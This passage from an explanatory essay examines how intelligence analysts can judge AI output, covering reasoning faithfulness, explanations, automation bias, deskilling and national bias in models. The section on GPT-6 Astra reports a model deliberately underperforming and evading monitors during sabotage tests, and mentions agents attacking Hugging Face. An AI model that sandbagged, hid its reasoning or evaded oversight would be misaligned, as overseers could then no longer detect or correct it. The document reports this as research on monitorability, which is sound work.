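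Other researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that text. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, and recent work found that models often keep writing steps long after reaching an answer. An analyst can therefore put more weight on the written steps of a long calculation than on a page of reasons for thinking that a foreign leader is bluffing, because the model may have written those reasons after reaching its conclusion.

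The analyst can also test whether a document influenced the answer by removing it. If she suspects that last year's assessment did, she can run the question ten times with it and ten times without it. If the model calls a launch "likely" in nine of the runs with the assessment and only two of the runs without it, the assessment is affecting the answer, even if the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it.

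### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

Better models don't necessarily write more revealing reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a person or another program reading its reasoning is less able to detect what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

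These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. None of the tests involved an analyst asking for a summary of intercepts. The results don't show that Astra's stated reasons for an ordinary answer are false, but they weaken any assumption that reading those reasons is enough. OpenAI now wants auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

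Part of the dispute is about the model's design. In an ordinary model, each written step goes back through the whole network before the next one appears. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that Astra uses "looped" processing for part of its network. A loop sends the result of one block of calculations back through the same block several times without producing text in between. This can save a lot of computing power, but people can't read the intermediate results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for other reasons.

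Looping makes a model's reasoning unreadable for everyone, but the vendor decides whether to use it, and the vendor also has a commercial reason to hide reasoning. Kahn notes that competitors can train smaller models on it. If an intelligence agency's checking procedure depends on readable reasoning, the next software update could make that procedure unusable.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators worked out what had happened partly by reading the agents' chains of thought, according to a think-tank analyst quoted by Kahn. An intelligence analyst can likewise look for something suspicious in a model's written reasoning without assuming that it is complete. If the reasoning contains a mistake, she has a reason to doubt the answer, but reasoning without a visible mistake is only weak support for it.

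### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A good explanation should make people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Measuring whether they agree with the software more often is easier, but it can be misleading. Suppose a detector labels 100 vehicles and 80 of the labels are right. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 72 of the right labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she decides correctly 82 times. With explanations, she accepts 76 right labels and 15 wrong ones. She agrees with the detector 91 times instead of 82, but her correct decisions fall from 82 to 81.

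Bansal and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from law school entrance tests, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

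In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. People followed wrong suggestions less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. Explanations helped little when checking them took about as much effort as solving the maze. They conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many explanations fail because they don't make checking easier.

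The two results are compatible because some explanations are easier to check than others. A reader can quickly see whether a line drawn through a maze reaches the exit, but a paragraph of reasons for a reviewer's mood gives the reader more text and no quick way to test it. By that standard, a link to the exact sentence in an intercept is a good explanation for an analyst, and an attribution chart is a poor one unless she can check the inputs it lists. The experiments may make explanations look more useful than they would be in intelligence work, because a maze always contains the information needed to check an answer and a photograph of a vehicle under a net may not. None of the participants was working as an intelligence analyst, and an expert might notice faults in an explanation that a novice would miss.

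Elahi, in a thesis at Brunel University, tested predictions that combined several models. Explanations had only a limited effect on users' trust, but how much the models agreed significantly influenced what users did. Users also preferred one kind of SHAP chart to the other explanations. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to what will change their decisions, and an agency that asks its analysts to rate explanations may choose a chart that they like but that doesn't help them catch errors.

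### What intelligence staff ask for

Most research on intelligence staff records what they want from explanations, which helps in designing software but doesn't show that the explanations work. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a consultation-based study. According to UKAuthority, it found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics, and that how analysts handle a model's output depends heavily on their work setting. It recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. An engineer may need to know how a score changes with the threshold, while an analyst may need to know that the detector often confuses launchers with cranes.

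The study also called for analysts to help test prototypes, for a standard vocabulary, and for data scientists whom analysts can consult. The last proposal would again give analysts someone to phone, as they had when all their material came from colleagues. CREST's *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using AI In Intelligence Analysis* takes a similar view, treating the analyst and the software as parts of a larger system that includes the people who program the software and may choose its data. Those people can often explain more than the software can.

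*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), which draws on interviews with six Defence Intelligence analysts, argues that explaining an output isn't enough. Users should also be able to inspect the process behind it and verify its goals and constraints. With a search tool, for example, they would see which databases it searched and which it skipped, and so could notice an omission that wouldn't appear in any explanation of the results.

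Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials received fictitious results from an imaginary classifier. All 16 were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret. Only a minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the models, but the group wanted other supporting evidence they could understand, from secret or open sources. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

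A request for corroboration is easier to satisfy than a request to explain the model. If a detector reports a launcher at a garrison, an intercept that places one there supports the label even if no one can explain how the detector works, as long as the intercept is independent of the detector. But corroboration takes time, and Hughes and colleagues warn that doing it by hand could cancel out the speed that made the software attractive.

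*The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) considers the demand for transparency alongside collaboration, accountability and management. Vogel's later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis* (2026), argues that agencies need to consider such human factors before they design and deploy the tools. Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that secrecy limits their review, which relies on public information and mostly on American sources. They also note that research on the ethics of using AI for analysis, rather than collection, has only just begun.

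### Is a tested record better than an explanation?

Some researchers think the search for explanations has distracted people from the simpler question of whether a tool works. Davis, Glenski and colleagues complain in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that a narrow focus on trust has led research on explainable AI away from established empirical methods. People rely on many things they can't explain, including medicines and their own recognition of faces, because these have a good record.

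Blanchard and Taddeo describe a case that supports this view. Researchers at the University of Missouri built a neural network to find surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China. It was as accurate as human analysts, at 90 per cent, and eighty times faster. An analyst can use such a system without knowing how it recognises a site, because she can look at each place it marks. The system's error rates on this kind of terrain would be more useful to her than a convincing explanation for every site.

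The argument is persuasive for software that makes the same kind of judgement thousands of times, because tests show how often it is wrong and explanations don't. But a test result is an average. If 83 per cent of alerts at garrisons are right, the test can't show whether a particular alert is among the other 17 per cent. A map that highlights the shed instead of the vehicle may give the analyst a reason to think the alert is wrong.

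Explanations can also expose a bad test. If every launcher in the test images stood beside the same kind of shed, a detector that had learned to recognise sheds would score very well, and a few saliency maps could reveal the mistake before anyone used the detector elsewhere. Test results also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models became less accurate over time in 91 per cent of cases, so an agency that relies on testing has to repeat it regularly.

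The argument is weakest for questions that arise only once, such as whether a particular leader will order a particular launch, because a model can't have a track record on them. The analyst has only the model's stated reasons, and she can't be sure that they produced its answer, but she can still judge them on their merits. If one reason is that the launch crews have returned from leave, she can check the report, assess its reliability and decide how much it supports a launch. The reasoning may be sound even if it played no part in the model's calculation. Once she has checked the evidence, she can show in her own assessment that it supports the judgement, as the tradecraft standards require. She still has to search for reports that the model left out, because its stated reasons may not reveal what influenced its choice of evidence.

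## Do people trust machine output too much or too little?

An analyst who has a detector's error rates and links to a draft's sources must still decide how much to trust the machine's output. Automation bias is giving that output more weight than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it even where it is more accurate than the analyst's own judgement. A single mistake does not prove either, since an analyst who accepts an error from a tool that is right 95% of the time may have been unlucky.

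Too much trust in machine output and too little have both led to deaths. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in automated aircraft identification and partly to an organisational habit of leaving decisions to the automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own.

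Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An imagery analyst makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, such as accepting the label "launcher" on a crane. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the machine didn't flag it, for example by never opening an image in which the software marked nothing.

### Why people stop checking

People have limited attention and tend to direct it where they expect trouble. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a 2026 paper on language models' advice, cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) of research in aviation, medicine and military settings. They attributed both complacency about automated systems and the habit of adopting their advice unchecked to how people divide their attention.

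A long record of correct output makes checking look like a waste of time. If a check takes four minutes and one output in 20 is wrong, the analyst spends an average of 80 minutes checking for each error she finds. If one in 100 is wrong, she spends 400 minutes, and she may go weeks without finding one. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

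A more accurate tool can reduce errors in the finished work even if the analyst stops checking its output. If a tool makes ten errors in 100 outputs and the analyst catches six, four get through. If an improved version makes only one error and she no longer checks, one gets through. The assessments are then more accurate, unless the remaining error is the one that matters most.

Time pressure may lead people to trust machine output too much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings on this as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. It also cites research in which less confident people sought more advice. If the same is true of analysts, one who is new to a country would rely on a tool more than a colleague who has covered it for ten years, and she is also less able to notice its mistakes.

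Older aids gave a warning light or a number, but a language model explains its advice fluently and in an authoritative tone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that such explanations make the advice seem more credible.

Many experiments measure only errors of commission, because it is easy to give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. In a well-known exception from 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked undergraduates to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students whose computer aid failed to announce certain events noticed 59 per cent of them, although the gauges in front of them were accurate. Students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events. The situation resembles a scan in which the software has left a launcher unmarked, although undergraduates at a simulator differ greatly from imagery analysts.

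### Advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a national security task, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer.

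The text attributed the recommendation to an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and described that adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. There was no real AI, and the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated probability of switching answers was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those near the average and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They suggest that complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more discriminating.

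The curve is real but shallow, and it measures switching, which includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Few people are at the top end, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The best evidence that knowledge improves judgement comes from people who had done badly in practice. When they switched, about half of those with little AI background moved to the right answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent of those with the most.

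The advice was wrong about half the time, so on a choice between two answers it was no better than guessing. People couldn't have known that, and some had read that the algorithm was extensively tested. The experiment therefore shows how far people defer to a description of a machine, which matters when a vendor writes the description. It can't show how they would treat a detector after using it daily for a year.

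Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. Whether people favoured AI or human advice depended on how well the adviser had been tested. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but an untested AI more often than an untested human.

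Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. The researchers also looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups. They estimated that cadets had an 8 per cent chance of following the AI in those rounds, and the comparison group 18 per cent.

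Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it wasn't (4.6 per cent), whereas the matched members of the public barely distinguished between the two.

Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include many rounds in which people already had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and had no reason to switch. The comparison covers 1,592 rounds played by the public, close to the 1,560 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

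The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but they can't prove it, because the cadets volunteered, took the survey three years after the public did and were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the public's 52 per cent. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. AI background had no detectable effect in this smaller sample, so the study doesn't confirm the earlier curve.

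Cadets are closer to analysts than members of the public are, but neither group has spent years looking at the same airfields. Some evidence suggests that professionals would do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake. When experts did something like their real job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Few such studies exist, however, and they do not rule out automation bias in an analyst who is tired, rushed or new to a subject.

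### Do people and machines do better together?

An agency that keeps an analyst in the loop usually hopes that the analyst and the software together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to detecting fake reviews. In over 95 per cent of the cases, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

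They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Same, for creating text or other open-ended content | +0.19 |
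| Same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 effects and could be chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's answers made no significant difference.

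One research team gave people three image and text tasks, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each. In two of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. On the reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

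That is hard when the analyst is less accurate than the machine. Suppose she is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the machine about 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they will both be right 63 times and both wrong three times. The machine alone will be right 27 times and the analyst alone seven times. If she accepts 70 per cent of the machine's valid corrections, she ends up with at most 89 right answers, even if she keeps her own answer every time she alone is right. To beat the machine, she must accept most of its valid corrections and also reject enough of its wrong ones. For example, if she accepts 90 per cent of the valid corrections and rejects half of the wrong ones, she gets just under 91 right answers.

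The pooled experiments predate most current language models, but newer medical trials seem to show similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources. In another, doctors who used it to decide on treatment scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it first or as a second opinion, but doctors with AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

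As models improve, agencies will more often find that the machine outperforms the analyst and that human review lowers accuracy. That is a reason to divide the work, giving the software the parts it does better and the analyst the rest. Only three of the experiments in the pool tested a division fixed in advance, too few to show whether it works. To divide the work well, an agency would need to know which tasks the software does better and which the analyst does better, but most agencies do not track the accuracy of their own forecasts.

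### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Analysts are supposed to check a model's claims against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how well 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries did this. Most had at least four years' experience after their training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with links to medical texts. They judged whether each cited text supported the system's answer, and they could change their own answers.

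The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. However, counts in the paper imply that the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time.

Their decisions varied greatly with whether they thought a citation backed the answer:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | None did |
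|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: took the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors were sensible, on average, to trust answers supported by a citation, because the system was right much more often on those. But the same habit led them to abandon 15 correct answers. The most striking figure is based on small numbers. The experiment also didn't vary the citations at random, so some doctors may have found the wrong answer persuasive for another reason and then read the citation generously.

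Llama-4 Scout is well behind the best models of 2026, which would probably give fewer wrong answers. But doctors may still find it just as hard to reject a wrong answer that appears to be supported. The experiment closely resembles an analyst's work, because trained people had linked sources and time to read them. Intelligence sources, however, are less reliable than medical textbooks and may contain false information planted to mislead the analyst.

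A better check is whether the cited passage would fit a rival answer just as well, as the missile brigade's request for fuel did.

### What intelligence staff describe

Direct evidence from intelligence work is scarce. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked professionals to describe real incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The most prominent reasons were how well the system performed and whether they could understand it, and most incidents involved more than one reason.

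Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 30 incidents from 29 people in the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. He found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with the system had affected someone's trust in it. In ten, the issue was whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system. In seven, it was the quality of the data that people had labelled or entered. One participant complained that analysts who labelled training data could not record their confidence or answer "I don't know".

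Some of this distrust is well founded. Poor labels produce poor detectors, so an analyst has reason to doubt a detector if inexperienced staff labelled its training images. Her doubt would become algorithm aversion if good test results didn't change her mind. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023) warns that people who distrust a tool will work around it or refuse to use it, regardless of its performance.

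Another participant described the opposite problem among intelligence customers. His team needed a month or more to work out an answer, and by then the customers had "already latched on to the AI output". The analysts then had to tell the customers that they had given their own superiors a wrong figure.

The study records what people remember about their trust, not whether their decisions were right, and 30 incidents can't show how common each problem is. The participants spoke before chat-based language models came into wide use, so their complaints concern earlier systems.

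### Which remedies work?

Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer has the best experimental support for reducing over-reliance. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues made people answer first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best.

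Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect people from its mistakes. The dermatologists in Chanda's study all answered first, but when the AI was wrong they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

The results are weaker for text than for choices between fixed options. Ashktorab and colleagues gave 34 people eight tasks each, editing a language model's replies to employees' questions to match a reference document. Some replies contained invented information. Three forcing measures, which the researchers called highlighting, formulating and reading first, improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented information.

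Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's answer to it, even where the two conflicted. An analyst who did the same could write that one doubtful source reports an exercise, then add the model's statement that several sources confirm it. An analyst who judges first therefore also needs to compare that judgment with the model's answer and choose between them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a model's text can be partly correct, which makes over-reliance harder to measure than when a recommendation is simply right or wrong.

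An all-source analyst can do this by reading the main reports and writing two or three sentences, including a likelihood, before she opens the model's draft. If that takes 20 minutes, it uses more than a quarter of the 70 minutes that a draft with exact source links saved in the earlier example. It also gives her agency a record of how often she changed her mind after reading the draft, and in which direction.

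**Planted errors** can test whether analysts are still checking machine output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions suggestions that organisations run "reliance drills" or periodic tests to detect over-reliance on AI. It reports no measured effect, so the case for drills is mainly that they would show how often analysts catch errors, which nobody knows now. If an analyst catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent, so an agency would have to pool results from a whole team. It would also need a reliable way to remove the errors she missed before an assessment went out, and analysts may resent being tricked by their managers.

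Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. An agency that praises analysts for the number of reports they produce could instead discourage them from checking machine output. Accountability cannot help analysts who lack the time or access to check it.

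Training is the most likely explanation for the cadets' good results, but no one has isolated its effect. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm by making cautious people overconfident. Bengio and colleagues say that the value of teaching "AI literacy" depends heavily on the task, the people and the setting. A course on the errors made by the analyst's own tool seems more promising than a general lecture on neural networks, but it also needs testing.

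**Feedback on outcomes** should let people match their trust to a tool's record, but it can also make them reluctant to use the tool. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Showing analysts the machine's errors beside their own on the same cases would be fairer. This is feasible for short-term forecasts and for vehicles that someone later identifies, but many other intelligence questions never get a clear answer, or get one only after the analyst has moved to another job.

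Explanations of AI output, the remedy developers most often offer, also have a poor record. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Can someone judge drafts without having learned to write them?

All these remedies depend on the analyst being able to find the error if she looks. She may lose that ability if she rarely does the work herself, and a new analyst may never develop it.

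The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the software arrived and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of those after.

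That is a drop of about a fifth among 19 experienced doctors. But the researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. The drop also appeared within three months, which is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively when it was off. If so, better habits would fix the problem faster than retraining.

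Searching video for a small abnormality resembles an imagery analyst's work. It is much less like weighing an intercept against a human source, so we can infer little about all-source analysts from the one-fifth figure.

Two of the incidents Dorton collected come from intelligence work. In both, someone lost trust in an AI system because colleagues had come to depend on it and no longer knew enough to recognise its mistakes. One participant said of the specialists meant to supervise the system, "they aren't able to pick out errors". These are two people's opinions of their colleagues, whose skills were not tested.

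The concern about junior analysts is that they may never develop the skills they need. A junior who writes a first draft has to decide which reports matter and how likely an event is, then defend those judgments to a mentor. Pfaff fears that such exchanges will become rarer if a model writes the draft. The draft may also look better than anything the junior could have written, so neither she nor her mentor may notice what she doesn't understand. Liu and Gao cite recent research on office work with language models in which people who received fluent help felt they understood the subject well but learned the least.

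Junior analysts may learn more from checking machine output than the gloomiest predictions suggest. Editors and examiners learn partly by judging other people's work, and a junior who traces forty claims to their sources each week will read a great deal of raw reporting. She might also learn from comparing her own hypotheses with a model's. Some old skills may stop mattering, as searching paper files did. But the most valuable parts of checking, such as noticing that a report is missing or that an officer's phrasing is odd for him, depend on knowing the subject, and people usually acquire that knowledge by working through the evidence without an answer in front of them.

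Bengio and colleagues say the long-term evidence is thin. They note that a temporary adjustment to a new tool can be hard to distinguish from a lasting loss, and they call the wider effects on institutions highly speculative. They also see a practical obstacle to any remedy, because people delegate work to AI for convenience. An agency that bans the tool for training purposes loses some of the benefit it bought the tool for.

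Regular practice need not take much time. If a model's draft saves 70 minutes and an analyst writes one assessment in five without one, she loses an average of 14 minutes per assessment. A junior analyst might write most of her assessments unaided in her first year and then use a model on subjects she has already covered. Managers could also score a sample of the unaided work each year for missed reports, unsupported claims and calibration, to see whether unaided skill was declining before they needed it.

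## How do bias and deception get into an automated assessment?

Software is biased when its errors tend in the same direction. A detector that misses launchers at random is only inaccurate, but one that mostly misses launchers parked in snow will understate the strength of northern garrisons. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but not bias.

Bias can arise unintentionally at every stage of the work, while deception is a deliberate attempt to distort the result. Deception usually comes from an adversary, though an analyst's own government may also press for a particular answer.

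### Two regions with 100 incidents each

Bias can begin with the choice of what to collect. Suppose two regions each have 100 armed incidents a month, but an agency directs 80 per cent of its collection at the first and 20 per cent at the second, and detects incidents in proportion. Its model receives 80 reports from the first region and 20 from the second, so it rates the first as four times as active and recommends keeping the 80–20 split. If the agency does so, it will receive the same number of reports from each region the next month, and the model will repeat its error.

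The model predicted 80 and 20, and the agency counted 80 and 20, so the forecast looks perfect. A calibration check would show no error because it compares the forecast with reports that the model's advice helped produce.

The same loop can inflate a small real difference. Suppose the first region has 110 incidents and the second 100, and the agency splits collection evenly at first, then resets the split each month to match the reports. The ratio of the first region's share to the second's grows by 10 per cent a month. After two years the first region gets about 91 per cent of the collection.

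The agency could expose the error in several ways:

- **Divide reports by effort.** Each region produces one report per unit of collection, so the reports give no sign that one is more active.
- **Change the split.** A month of equal collection would bring in 50 reports from each region.
- **Compare with an independent list.** Suppose a relief organisation has recorded 30 incidents in each region, and the agency's reports include 24 of the first 30 but only six of the second. The agency is detecting 80 per cent and 20 per cent of incidents, which implies totals of 100 (80 ÷ 0.8) and 100 (20 ÷ 0.2). If the organisation and the agency tend to miss the same incidents, these estimates will be too low.

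An agency could also assign a small share of its collection at random, whatever the model recommends. This produces fewer reports in the short run, but it gives the agency a regular check on the rest of its collection.

### Labels and goals

The people who label data can introduce bias even when they do their job properly. Blanchard and Taddeo describe EMBERS, a system funded by the US intelligence community's research agency to forecast events such as civil unrest and disease outbreaks. To measure the mood of a text, it used a list of English words that American college students had rated for emotional effect. The ratings may have described the students' reactions accurately, but the developers applied them to Latin America, where those reactions were a poor guide. "Graduate" and "diploma" had some of the highest scores, so a news story about jobless graduates burning their diplomas might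 have counted as cheerful. Translating the list would not have solved the problem, because a word can carry a different feeling in another language.

Developers also choose what a model should maximise. If they train a ranking tool to predict which tips analysts will open, it will learn the analysts' habits, including which countries they neglect. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, a launcher detector trained to maximise overall accuracy can score 99.9 per cent by never raising an alert.

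After a language model learns from its training text, its developers adjust it to give the kinds of answers they want, a stage called post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open-weight models before and after this stage. They wrote 79 short disputes, such as one over a military aircraft that one country had shot down, and inserted the names of different countries. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably.

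Before post-training, six of the seven models had only weak preferences between countries. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted towards it.

This is suggestive evidence from a small sample. If the shifts were random, at least six of the seven would still go the same way, either for or against the developer's home country, about one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. The early versions may also have had preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't bring out. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, whose early versions are rarely available to outsiders.

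### Measured bias on foreign-policy questions

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, 100 each about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In each scenario a country faces a decision and the model recommends one of two or three options. The researchers turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions by changing the countries' names.

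The models differed most on escalation. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, Russia or India. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less inclined to escalate. The models also tended to recommend less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The results were mostly the same when the researchers used only scenarios that applied to all five countries.

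A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the models more inclined to escalate. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

Countries have different forces and interests, so a difference in advice isn't necessarily an error, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios have no objectively correct answers. Analysts also usually ask what Beijing will do rather than what it should do. The benchmark did not test predictions, but if the same tendency affected them, a model would understate the risk of a Chinese or Russian attack. The benchmark also used only English, and the models it tested are now about two years old.

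In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) tried to supply the missing standard by comparing models with UN Security Council records. In one test, four older or smaller models voted on 66 failed draft resolutions as if they represented a permanent member. All four made the United States, Britain and France more supportive of the drafts than those countries had been. GPT-4o-mini made China and Russia much more hostile than they had been, while the other three made China slightly more supportive.

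Another test by Choi and colleagues shows how hard it is to define an unbiased answer. They told the models, falsely, that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution, and asked which one had most likely done it. Mistral's model named Russia about 89 per cent of the time. They count this as bias because nobody had vetoed those resolutions, but Russia is a sensible guess because it has cast more vetoes, including the Soviet Union's, than any other member. For their ranking tests, they built a standard from votes on failed drafts. China has the best human rights record of the five by that standard, so a model that ranks it lower counts as biased against it.

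### The name attached to a policy

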